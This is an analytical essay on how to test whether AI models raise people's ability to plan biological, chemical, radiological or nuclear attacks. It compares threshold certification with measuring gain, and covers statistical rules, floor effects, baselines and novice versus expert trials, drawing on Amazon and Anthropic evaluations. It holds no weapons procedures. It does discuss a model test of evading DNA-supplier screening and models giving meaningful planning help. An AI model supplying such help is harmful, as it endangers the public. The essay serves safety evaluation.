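Amazon split the participants in each domain into three groups of 35 to 49 people. Two groups wrote plans with only a search engine, and one of them revised its plans with the model on a second day. The third group had the model from the start. Amazon estimated a drafting gain by comparing plans written from scratch with and without the model, and a revision gain by comparing the revised plans with the originals.

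The revision gain may include the effect of extra time, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. Participants spent six hours on the first day and another four on the second, but no group revised its plans without the model. People given four more hours and a search engine would probably have improved their plans too.

The specialists scored each stage of a plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Amazon calls a gain material if at least one of these metrics meets two conditions in both the drafting and the revision comparison. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests to limit false alarms. It must also be at least 10% of the metric's scale, or one point on a 0-to-10 scale and 10 percentage points for a likelihood.

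An invented example shows how strict this is. Suppose scores on a 0-to-10 metric have a standard deviation of 2 points, a person's scores on the two days correlate at 0.6, and the correction covers 29 metrics, roughly the number Amazon's scheme produces for a chemical plan. With groups the size of the chemical ones, the drafting difference must exceed 1.14 points to be significant. If the true gain is one point in both comparisons, the metric will pass only about one time in five, and if it is 1.5 points, about four times in five.

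The rule therefore tends to produce a finding of no gain when the true gain is close to the minimum, but it should detect a much larger gain. A model needs to pass on only one metric, but this helps less than it seems to, because a plan that scores badly for accuracy will usually also score badly for completeness.

The requirement to pass both comparisons is harder to defend. A model that adds two points when people draft with it and nothing when they revise will almost never pass, even though an attacker with access to the model has no reason to write the first draft without it. This could easily happen in practice, since Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Requiring both does give confidence that a gain is real, as they argue, but it also makes a finding of no material gain much less reassuring.

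On some metrics, the plans written with the model scored too low for any gain to reach the ten percentage points the rule requires. Technical specialists gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, so the gain was at most seven points, even if the unassisted plans had no chance. A sevenfold rise from 1% to 7% would still not count as material. The nuclear plans, at 8% to 9%, had the same problem. This is a floor effect, although accuracy and completeness may still have had room to improve.

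It is unclear whether the radiological result meets Amazon's rule. Gupta and colleagues describe a significant drafting gain on technical metrics in their discussion and recommend investigating it. The rule also requires a large enough revision gain on the same metric, which the discussion doesn't identify. The reported ratings make such a gain less obvious. Technical specialists gave radiological plans drafted with the model a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, but gave revised plans only 17%. For the revision gain on this metric to be large enough, the same people's original plans must have averaged 7% or less.

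In response to the radiological finding, Amazon trained the model further against this kind of misuse and updated its content filters. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test. These steps were sensible even if the first result didn't strictly satisfy the rule, because a developer shouldn't ignore a large drafting gain just because the model was less useful for revision.

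### Novices who beat experts but not the models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices without AI, novices with several leading models of 2025, experts without AI, and the models alone. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with the models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

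Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% when they had the models, or roughly 3.5-fold. The best-known result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but the confidence interval the researchers give for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The odds of success at 5% are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives a success rate of 18%, close to the reported 17%, whereas 4.16 times 5% would be nearly 21%. The gain of about 12 percentage points is still large, but most answers were wrong even with the models' help.

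The two designs give consistent results on two SecureBio tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% without the models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. A tester using the expert average as the threshold would conclude that assisted novices had reached it on both tests, and a tester measuring the gain would find a large one.

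The two designs are harder to reconcile on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The models alone scored 49.2%, the experts 32.5% and the assisted novices 25.3%. If the expert score is the threshold, the models alone reach it, but novices using them don't. The questions were the same, so the difference can only come from who took the test. If the worry is a novice who seeks advice, 25.3% is the relevant score, at least until novices learn to use the models better.

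The researchers suspect that novices trusted the models too little. Of the novices with access, 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the answers of different models. A novice who can't tell which of two answers is right may reject the better one. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Novices working with models did beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They scored 27.8%, while the best model scored 21.1% and the average model 10.7%. The researchers take this as evidence that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended tasks. A simpler explanation may be that the novices could search the web, where a few found the questions posted in full, while the models alone had to answer from a single prompt.

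The only task set that showed no gain was a long virology task, on which novices scored 58.2% without the models and 53.4% with them. Both groups received the key scientific paper and only had to interpret it, which probably removed much of the help a model could have given. The result is also harder to interpret because a participant instruction was left out by accident and the models sometimes refused to help.

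The study's design is a reason for some caution about the rest of the results. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. They may have used what they learned from the models when working without them, which would shrink the measured gain. Some had experience evaluating language models, which could make the gain larger than it would be for other novices. Neither problem seems likely to account for a fivefold difference on the virology test. But the participants did all of this work on a computer, and the Cambridge laboratory trial, which used models from the same year, found no comparable gain in completing its core sequence.

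### Better protocols that would still fail

In April 2026 Anthropic published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. It ran automated tests on the model alone and trials in which biologists used it, and set a bar for each in advance or from earlier practice. The automated tests related to known weapons mostly came out above their bars:

| Test of the model alone | Bar | Result |
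|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the expert average | 57.4% |
| Getting past the checks of DNA suppliers | Usable designs that pass the checks | Not reached |

For novel weapons, Anthropic used a biological sequence design test that 57 people from the top of the American job market had also taken. The model's average score was above their 75th percentile but below the best person's score.

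In the first trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus whose recovery had already been published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. However, their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures and the best had two, while Anthropic's threshold was fewer than 1.8.

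This trial contains both designs. Its control arm lets it measure a gain, but Anthropic compares the assisted arm's result with a fixed bar. The model clearly helped the assisted arm, but that arm's result still fell well short of the bar.

Anthropic's bar is less strict than it may appear. If each of the 18 possible failures had an independent 10% chance of occurring, about 15% of protocols would contain none of them. With an average of 4.3 failures, fewer than 1% would. A model could therefore count as notable under Anthropic's bar even if five in six of its protocols were unusable. Anthropic also points out that a protocol that is perfect on paper can still fail in the laboratory.

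Anthropic calls the second trial an uplift trial too, but describes no control arm. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with the model to develop a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts graded their plans. A single plan would have met the threshold if the model had substantially improved it and someone could credibly carry it out. No plan met both conditions, and even the best had technical gaps. The graders could judge feasibility from the plan itself, but to judge how much the model had helped, they had to guess what the same biologist would have written without it.

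Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's "uplift" from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. That was enough to count as a signal for CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Nobody gave a 4, which would have meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Although the scale is called "uplift", most of it measures a level, because it compares the model with specialists of increasing ability.

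The wording of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, mattered as much as the results. At the time it covered any model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams, so a gain alone would have crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this would include Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such teams more productive. It instead judged the model against a level of capability, something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and decided that the model did not reach it.

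### Earlier and later Claude models

Anthropic had run the protocol trial on two earlier models, which makes it possible to see whether a better test score brings better protocols.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Critical failures with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 4.3 |

Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on the written test, but people who used it made one more critical error on average. The difference in errors may not be real, because the groups were small and those with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Still, all three models scored more than twice the expert average on the test, and none helped people write protocols that came close to the threshold.

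According to secondary accounts, Opus 4.5 gave a 1.97-fold gain over the internet alone. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the trial's rule-out threshold, the performance below which it considers the capability absent. A near doubling can leave people far from success, as with the rise from 2% to 4% in the invented tests.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported more mixed results for a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user, reported that the model gave them moderate to high help in planning a biological catastrophe, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. Groups this small can show a significant difference only if their scores barely overlap. Even a result in which all seven outscored all three would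 occur by chance one time in 120 if the model were useless.

The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might reach CB-2 came from a harmless task, designing a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Anthropic paired six biologists with AI experts. Two of the three teams with a generalist outperformed all three teams with a specialist. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which is relevant because CB-2 is about replacing rare specialists. That interpretation may be right, but all six teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Six teams would also be too few to reveal a modest advantage that specialists still had with the model.

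### Why the results disagree

| Disagreement | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Models pass the expert score in molecular biology, but novices using them don't | A different test-taker |
| Mythos Preview passes most automated tests, but its users' protocols fail | A different task |
| Amazon finds expert-level biological plans but no material gain | Partly a floor, partly a strict rule |
| Amazon finds expert-level chemical plans but no material gain | Possibly a strict rule, possibly good unassisted plans |
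| Mythos Preview's users beat the control arm but miss the bar | None: the gain is real and the level is not reached |

Mythos Preview's automated scores and its protocol results could differ because the model takes one test alone and people use it in the other. A tester can check this by giving both the same task, as Anthropic did in its protocol trial. The five protocols that the model wrote alone as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, only slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by people who used it. Its users were therefore not holding it back, and the gap must come mainly from the tasks and the passing thresholds.

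The tasks differ in how much a mistake matters. A protocol with 4.3 critical failures gets about three quarters of its 18 critical points right, which would be an excellent score on a knowledge test, but a protocol needs all 18 to be right.

Floors are easy to find if testers publish both groups' scores. If the assisted group's score is lower than the gain the rule requires, the metric can't show a material gain, and the tester should exclude that metric or use a ratio. Gupta and colleagues could have noticed the floor before the study by asking specialists to grade a few trial plans.

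Testers can also easily check the effect of a strict rule without new participants, by applying several reasonable rules to the same data and reporting which verdicts change. For Amazon, the obvious alternative is to count a large enough gain in either drafting or revision. Under this rule, the radiological verdict would stand if the drafting gain was as large as the paper suggests. It is unclear whether the chemical plans would pass, because Gupta and colleagues describe the revision gain on operational metrics as approaching the material threshold, and some of that gain may come from the additional four hours.

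No such check would remove the disagreement between the two measures in Anthropic's protocol trial. A larger trial would estimate both the gain and the number of critical failures more precisely, but the model could still help biologists considerably without enabling them to write a working protocol.

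## Which design suits a threshold test?

Whether a gain like that of Mythos Preview's users should trigger stricter safeguards depends on what the threshold is meant to mark. The model hasn't reached a threshold set where people can carry out an attack, but it may have reached one set where a model makes an attack noticeably more likely. Most published thresholds include the condition that people can carry out an attack, so certification should usually be the main test. Measuring the gain then helps to show whether the model is responsible for the result.

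### The case for certifying a level

A developer uses a capability threshold to decide whether to add safeguards, but a gain alone doesn't show how likely people are to succeed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), by Carter Musheno, an intern there, cites a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one. That ratio fits a rise in the success rate from 1% to 4.5% or from 40% to 76%, and few developers would respond to both in the same way.

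Writing a minimum gain into the threshold doesn't solve this. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it as the main measure. They suggest that regulators could require a review when the ratio exceeds a set value, and they give 5 as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% has a ratio of 5, whereas a rise from 25% to 100% has a ratio of only 4.

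If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if the true unaided rate is zero, but a trial can only show that nobody in its control arm succeeded. Suppose the true success rate is 1% with or without the model, and the arms are the size of those in Cambridge. There is then about a one-in-four chance that nobody in the control arm succeeds and at least one person in the assisted arm does, which would raise the flag for a model that doesn't improve the success rate.

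The choice of questions is another reason to prefer certification, because the questions that best measure gain are less informative about ability near the cut. Suppose, on the ability scale of item response theory, that novices are at −2 without the model and at 0 with it, and that the cut is at 2. A question with a difficulty of −1 shows this change best, because 27% of unaided novices and 73% of assisted ones answer it correctly. On a question with a difficulty of 2, the success rate rises only from 2% to 12%, so a tester who keeps the questions with the largest rise will drop it. But at the cut, it takes 5.5 of the easier questions to provide as much information as one of the harder ones. The conflict eases as assisted novices approach the cut, but even if they reached it, the most sensitive question would have a difficulty of 0, and a tester would need 2.4 such questions to match one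 with a difficulty of 2.

Gekker and colleagues advise testers to decide, before building a set of tests, whether it will measure absolute risk, marginal risk (the increase over what other technology already allows) or residual risk (what remains if safeguards hold). Each needs different evaluations. They also recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and less on risk thresholds. Experts can agree more easily on whether a model succeeds in 10% of attempts than on an estimate of harm that depends on how many people will attack.

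Without a control arm, evaluators using a level test can still attribute a result to the model that it didn't cause. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial the company ran in 2024 with eight people, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The trial found no sign of a gain, but everyone did surprisingly well on the fairly basic protocols. If Anthropic had tested only the people with Claude against a modest cut score, it might have concluded that the model enabled them to do the work, when the internet alone would have been enough.

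### The case for measuring a gain

The harm caused by releasing a model is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred without it. On this view, a high score on a task that people can already do is no reason for concern, and restricting such a model loses its benefits without making anyone safer.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the usual safety tests don't measure this difference. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so they are hard to interpret as measures of risk. Red-teamers try to provoke harmful answers and usually stop once they get one, without checking whether anyone could use it or could have found it with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model on the same tasks. The model-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's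 answer.

Writing for CSIS, Musheno makes a similar argument with the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the actor's existing resources, such as money, skill, materials and staff, and a model may add some of the missing ones. Musheno recommends measuring how much closer a model moves novices, experts, organisations and states to the gate. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so it may give almost no help to a lone novice but a good deal to a state with a civilian nuclear programme.

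This image supports certifying a level as much as it supports measuring a gain, because the gate is at a fixed level. If the gate is at rung 10, a novice who starts at rung 4 and gains three rungs from the model is still three short, while a trained group that starts at rung 8 and gains two reaches it. The smaller gain is the dangerous one, and a tester can recognise this only by knowing where the gate is.

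A more serious objection concerns the baseline. Suppose five companies sell equally good models, and any one of these models raises novices' success rate from 5% to 45%. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds nothing to what the other four already provide, even though the five together add 40 percentage points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline without modern AI to one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. With a pre-AI baseline, each of the five companies would report a gain of 40 percentage points.

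*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns that judging risk relative to competitors could erode safety standards. This might happen gradually, through small increases in risk that nobody notices, or suddenly, if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow. The total risk may also rise when a company copies a careless rival, since accidents such as harmful health advice are likely to increase with the number of users. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. That calculation works if each company adds separate risk. If their models are substitutes, as in the example of the five companies, a company's marginal contribution can be zero, which strengthens the objection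 to judging companies by their marginal risk.

Defenders of measuring gain can answer most of this by fixing the baseline at a date before modern AI, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline prevents gradual drift, but it gets harder to test each year. Paskov and colleagues class the choice of a control group among the problems that standard remedies from other fields don't solve for language models. GovAI notes that marginal risk is still generally easier to measure than absolute risk. That is true, but risk depends on how many people attack and what damage they do, and certifying a capability requires neither figure.

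Developers often make two decisions, which suit different designs. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) separates "enabling capability thresholds", at which a model could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards, from thresholds for deciding whether the model is acceptable with those safeguards in place. The first decision is mainly about the model's level of capability. The Forum says that developers choose between a fixed historical standard and marginal risk especially when making the second decision. A comparison with what is already available is more defensible there, because a company can reasonably argue that releasing a protected model changes little, but it shouldn't use the same argument to deny that the model has a dangerous capability.

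### When the gain is a change in the pass rate

Testers often combine the designs by setting a cut score and reporting how many more people pass it with the model. American schools have long used this measure. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law signed in 2002, states reported the percentage of pupils who scored at or above "proficient", and the public judged schools by how that percentage changed. Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with "proficiency"* that these percentages give a limited and unrepresentative picture of how scores are changing.

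Suppose scores without the model follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation, so the curve keeps its shape and its mean moves to 0.5. Two testers who choose different cut scores will report the following:

| Cut score | Pass without the model | Pass with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
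| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |

The model helps everyone by the same amount in both rows. The difference in points is large at a cut of 0.25 because most people are near that cut, so a small improvement moves many of them above it. Few people are near a cut of 2, so the difference in points is smaller there, although the ratio is larger.

If both curves are normal and equally wide, a reader can recover the shift from the pass rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve below which a share p of people fall. The shift in standard deviations is

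shift = z(p₁) − z(p₀)

where p₀ and p₁ are the pass rates without and with the model. Both rows of the table give 0.5. For the four invented results from the start, the rise from 5% to 25% is a shift of 0.97, from 40% to 60% is 0.51, from 2% to 4% is 0.30, and from 58% to 60% is 0.05. Two gains of 20 points can therefore reflect quite different amounts of help, and so can two gains of two points.

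This conversion fails if the model changes the spread of the scores. Suppose the model doesn't change the average but helps a few gifted users a lot and confuses others, so the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5. The share above a cut of 2 then rises from 2.3% to 9.1%. Now suppose the model raises the average by 0.3 but makes people's work more alike, reducing the standard deviation to 0.7. It then appears helpful at a cut of 0.25, where the share above the cut rises from 40% to 53%, but harmful at a cut of 2, where the share falls from 2.3% to 0.8%.

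Ho recommends looking at the whole distribution of scores. This is clearly right for schools, because a pupil's progress matters wherever she starts. It is less clearly right for a dangerous capability. If an attack really does become feasible at the cut score of 2, the fourfold rise in the number of people above it is the most important result, and an average gain of zero would be dangerously reassuring. The change in the pass rate is therefore a good measure for a threshold test if someone has justified the cut score, but a poor general measure of how much a model helps.

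The American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2021) likewise describes the percentage above a cut as a clear, static measure that allows comparisons between groups, but warns that it can mislead people about trends. Short tests add another difficulty. *Variability in Percentage Above Cut Scores Due to Discreteness in Score Scale*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, shows that the percentage can change considerably when a test has few questions near the cut and many people score there. If 12% of participants score exactly 14 out of 20, moving the pass mark from 14 to 15 lowers the pass rate by 12 percentage points, more than many models would add to it.

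### Matching the design to the question

The best design depends on which of four questions a developer needs to answer.

| Question | Design | Compare with | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the level been reached? | Threshold certification | A cut score fixed in advance | Many tasks close to the cut |
| Did the model cause it? | Randomised trial scored against the same cut | People without AI | Tasks at the cut that few people manage alone |
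| How much does this release add? | Gain-based | People with the tools and models already available | Tasks on which success can still rise |
| Is capability rising? | The same test on successive models | Earlier models | Tasks spread over a wide range of difficulty |

A single trial can answer the first two questions, but it needs more participants than its designers may expect. A trial just large enough to detect a rise from 5% to 20% would estimate the assisted success rate only to within about nine percentage points, so it could not show that the rate was above a 15% threshold.

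When the required gain is a ratio, the sample size also depends on the baseline rate. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. This takes about 77 people per arm for a fivefold rise from 5% to 25%, but about 470 per arm for a fivefold rise from 1% to 5%.

### Cheap tests first, trials later

Few developers can run a trial for every model, so it is practical to start with a cheap test of the level. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported Lawrence Chan of METR as saying that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify calling their models safe. A model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. But Luca Righetti, who later helped to run the Cambridge trial, had pointed out in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024)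 that while a model that fails such a test is probably safe, nobody knows whether one that passes is dangerous.

Anthropic went through these stages with Claude Opus 4. Its knowledge scores rose, and in a trial that gave participants up to two days, people who used it wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon than people with only the internet. Anthropic then switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training, and it co-sponsored a larger laboratory trial. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considered the precaution largely justified, although it found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons. By the ratio in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, the gain from Opus 4 was 2.5. This was the highest of the nine ratios they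 list, but half their example value of 5.

The order of the stages is sound, but combining two tests can let more dangerous models go undetected. If the cheap test flags 90% of dangerous models and the trial detects 80% of those, together they catch only 72%. The cheap test should therefore have a low cut score, since a missed model could do far more harm than an unnecessary trial. A developer also needs a policy for the months between the alarm and the trial's result. Anthropic kept its safeguards on, which seems the right default, because otherwise the slow pace of trials would become a reason to release a model without protection.

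In an essay for METR, Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to validate the benchmarks that developers use for each release in between. The proposal applies only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it doesn't suit models whose weights anyone can download. It also doesn't suit situations where even a few months of elevated risk would be intolerable. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took months to develop.

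Righetti's figures cast doubt on the common belief that trials cost too much. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million. He puts the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives a wider gap: tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a benchmark and millions for an adequate trial. It also stresses that rerunning a benchmark on a new model is much cheaper than building it. Righetti replies that models surpass most benchmarks within months, which leaves less time for the cost to pay off. He considers people scarcer than money, since the trial took four people's dedicated work for over a year.

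It is less clear how a trial would validate a benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a regression that predicts the gain from a model's scores on several benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the gain as a ratio, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers would run a new trial as a spot check, or when the predicted gain exceeds a set limit. But the nine ratios in the review come from five evaluations with different tasks. That is too little data to estimate several weights reliably, and two trials a year would add to it slowly. A regression also can't predict further gains from a benchmark on which models already score 100%.

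SecureBio has a more detailed proposal, which it calls finding "correlates of uplift". Researchers would go through a trial's records, identify where the model failed to steer people around a common mistake, and check whether newer models make the same error on a benchmark about the method involved. This needs less data than a regression and would show why a newer model might help more. But it can't establish that a novice would have succeeded with better advice, because she might have failed at the next step.

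Six months may also be too long, since benchmarks validated in spring might be out of date by autumn. Righetti mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants as new models come out. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so a continuous trial might be better if the risk were changing quickly.

### Novices or experts?

Even a well-run trial won't persuade people who think it tested the wrong participants. Anthropic's early work focused on non-experts, on the advice of biodefence specialists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and should come long before help for novices, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Developers who wait for novices to succeed may therefore react years too late. The post also points out that real attackers have often had training. The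 Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

A commenter replied that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wants to kill millions, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but an expected 0.2 among the 200,000 Americans with doctorates in biology. The author answered that this doesn't affect the value of an early warning, and that an expert's attack would do more damage on average.

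On the commenter's numbers, a trial could hardly settle this. Suppose a model raises experts' chance of success by 50 percentage points. With 0.2 malicious experts, that adds 0.1 expected successes. Among 300 malicious novices, a gain of only 0.033 percentage points, or one extra success in 3,000 attempts, would add as many. No feasible trial could detect such a gain, so finding "no effect on novices" can't show that experts are the greater danger. The calculation is crude, since the share of people with bad intentions may differ between the groups, but more realistic figures would not make so small a gain easier to detect.

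The claim that experts benefit first is plausible but unproven. An expert gains little from being told how to do a task they already know, so a novice could benefit sooner on such tasks. The people most worth testing may be those between novice and expert. SecureBio suspects that the first offenders would be people who were already almost capable and got a little extra help. Another commenter on the post named people with a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry who are good at using AI.

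Experts differ much more from one another than novices do, so the post recommends a crossover design, which compares each expert's work with and without the model. Another commenter thought that randomly assigning about 100 experts to two groups would be enough. That would take more people than a crossover trial, but no expert would learn from the model before working without it. Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects these trials to be much harder than the Cambridge trial, because recruiting teams of experts is difficult and success in new research has no agreed definition.

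Which design is useful also depends on the participants. Most novices fail a standard laboratory procedure unaided, so testing whether they reach the level with a model's help is informative. Experts can already do the procedure, so a tester could learn only whether they finished faster with the model, for example whether postdoctoral researchers needed 40% less time. To certify a dangerous level among experts, the test has to use a task they can't yet complete on their own.

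## What can be done without a useful no-model baseline?

If experts can't yet complete a task on their own, almost all the participants in a control arm of experts will fail. What is wrong with the baseline determines whether a tester should still recruit a control arm and, if not, what to compare the assisted arm with.

### How baselines fail

A control arm in which everyone fails is the least serious problem. If none of 76 people succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate without the model is below 3.9%. The gain in percentage points is then almost the same as the assisted arm's success rate. Only the ratio of the assisted rate to the unaided rate remains unknown, because the unaided rate could be 3% or one in a million.

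Real attacks have no control arm in which to count failures. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which tries to convert developers' differing thresholds into common ones, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that sophisticated biological attacks have practically never succeeded in modern times. We therefore can't use past cases to check estimates of how often such attacks would succeed without a model, as we can to some extent for cyberattacks.

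The baseline can also be too high, because some people in the control arm use AI despite the rules. Suppose a share c of them use a model as good as the one under test. The measured gain shrinks to (1 − c) times the true gain, so if a quarter of the control arm uses AI, a true gain of 20 points looks like 15. A tester who knows c can recover the true gain by dividing the measured gain by 1 − c, provided the people who used AI are otherwise like everyone else. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues had little to correct, because the four people who admitted using AI did so in at most a quarter of their sessions.

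"Without AI" is harder to define when ordinary tools include AI. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had the coding assistant Copilot, so even early studies compared one kind of automation with another. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish a study's control condition from the reference point that people use to compare results across studies or over time. A trial with a sound control condition can still be a poor test of a threshold, for example if the control arm uses this year's tools and the threshold refers to those of 2021. Conversely, a success rate measured in 2021 may be out of date for a developer who wants to know what a release adds today.

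Some trials are too slow or too dangerous to run. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, with or without a model, so they have to use a harmless stand-in task, which can usually include a control arm. If a trial would take too long, they may be able to reuse an old control arm or compare the new model with an earlier one. Neither option helps much when the model acts alone, because there is no person whose unaided performance could serve as a baseline.

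### What the assisted arm shows by itself

Let p₀ again be the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. Because p₀ can't be negative,

p₁ − p₀ ≤ p₁

If 4% of people succeed with the model, it can't have raised the success rate by more than four percentage points, however many would have succeeded without it. A low level therefore rules out a large absolute gain, but a high level could occur with little or no gain.

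The ratio p₁/p₀ has no such limit. A 4% success rate with the model is twice a baseline of 2%, but 400 times a baseline of 0.01%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A low success rate with the model is reassuring to a developer who measures risk this way, but much less so to one who believes that only the ratio carries over from a trial to real attacks.

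In the Cambridge trial, four of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence, or 5.2%. The true rate could be higher, because four successes might have been bad luck. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate p at which four or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(77, k) p^k (1 − p)^(77 − k) = 0.05, for k from 0 to 4

The solution is 11.5%, so with 95% confidence the models added no more than 11.5 percentage points for people like these participants, even if none of them could have succeeded alone. Without the control arm, a developer could have ruled out a threshold gain of 15 points but not one of 10.

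This bound rises to 13.7% if a tester excludes the 13 people who dropped out of the assisted arm, assuming all four successes were among the 64 who remained.

The control arm was still worth having because it put a tighter limit on the gain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between arms has an upper end of 6.9 points. At the same confidence level, the assisted arm alone limits the gain to 12.8 points. If all 153 participants had used the models and the same share had succeeded, that limit would have been about 10 points, still above 6.9. When a control arm is feasible, dropping it is a poor way to save participants.

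The assisted arm is most informative when nobody in it succeeds. If 59 people all fail with the model, a tester can rule out a gain of more than five percentage points with 95% confidence. If 598 people all fail, the upper limit on the gain falls to half a point. The two-arm trial in the earlier example needed about 28,000 people to detect a gain that small. But the assisted arm alone can set such a low limit only if almost nobody succeeds with the model. If 2% of people succeed, adding participants can't bring the limit below two points. These limits apply only to the models and users in the trial.

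### How high could the baseline be?

When many people succeed with the model, the tester can work out how high the unknown baseline, p₀, would have to be to change the conclusion. If the required gain is d points, the model provides it as long as p₀ is at most p₁ − d, where p₁ is the success rate with the model. For example, if 60% succeed with the model and the required gain is 20 points, the conclusion holds for any baseline up to 40%. If the threshold is instead a ratio r of p₁ to p₀, the baseline can be at most p₁/r.

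| Success with the model | Largest possible gain | Highest baseline for a 20-point gain | Highest baseline for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 points | Impossible | 2% |
| 25% | 25 points | 5% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60 points | 40% | 30% |
| 90% | 90 points | 70% | 45% |

This break-even analysis is easier than estimating the baseline because it needs only an upper limit. Specialists who disagree about whether 5% or 30% of novices could do a task alone may all agree that fewer than 40% could. The tester can then conclude that the gain is at least 20 points.

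The tester should allow for chance in the assisted arm too. If 60 of 100 people succeed, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate is about 51%, so the highest safe baseline falls from 40% to 31%. The specialists' estimate of 30% is then barely low enough.

A high success rate doesn't give the tester this leeway under every reading of a threshold. On the strict reading of "enables", for example, at least half of people must succeed with the model and at most 10% without it. Even if everyone in the assisted arm succeeds, the tester still has to show that the baseline is no higher than 10%.

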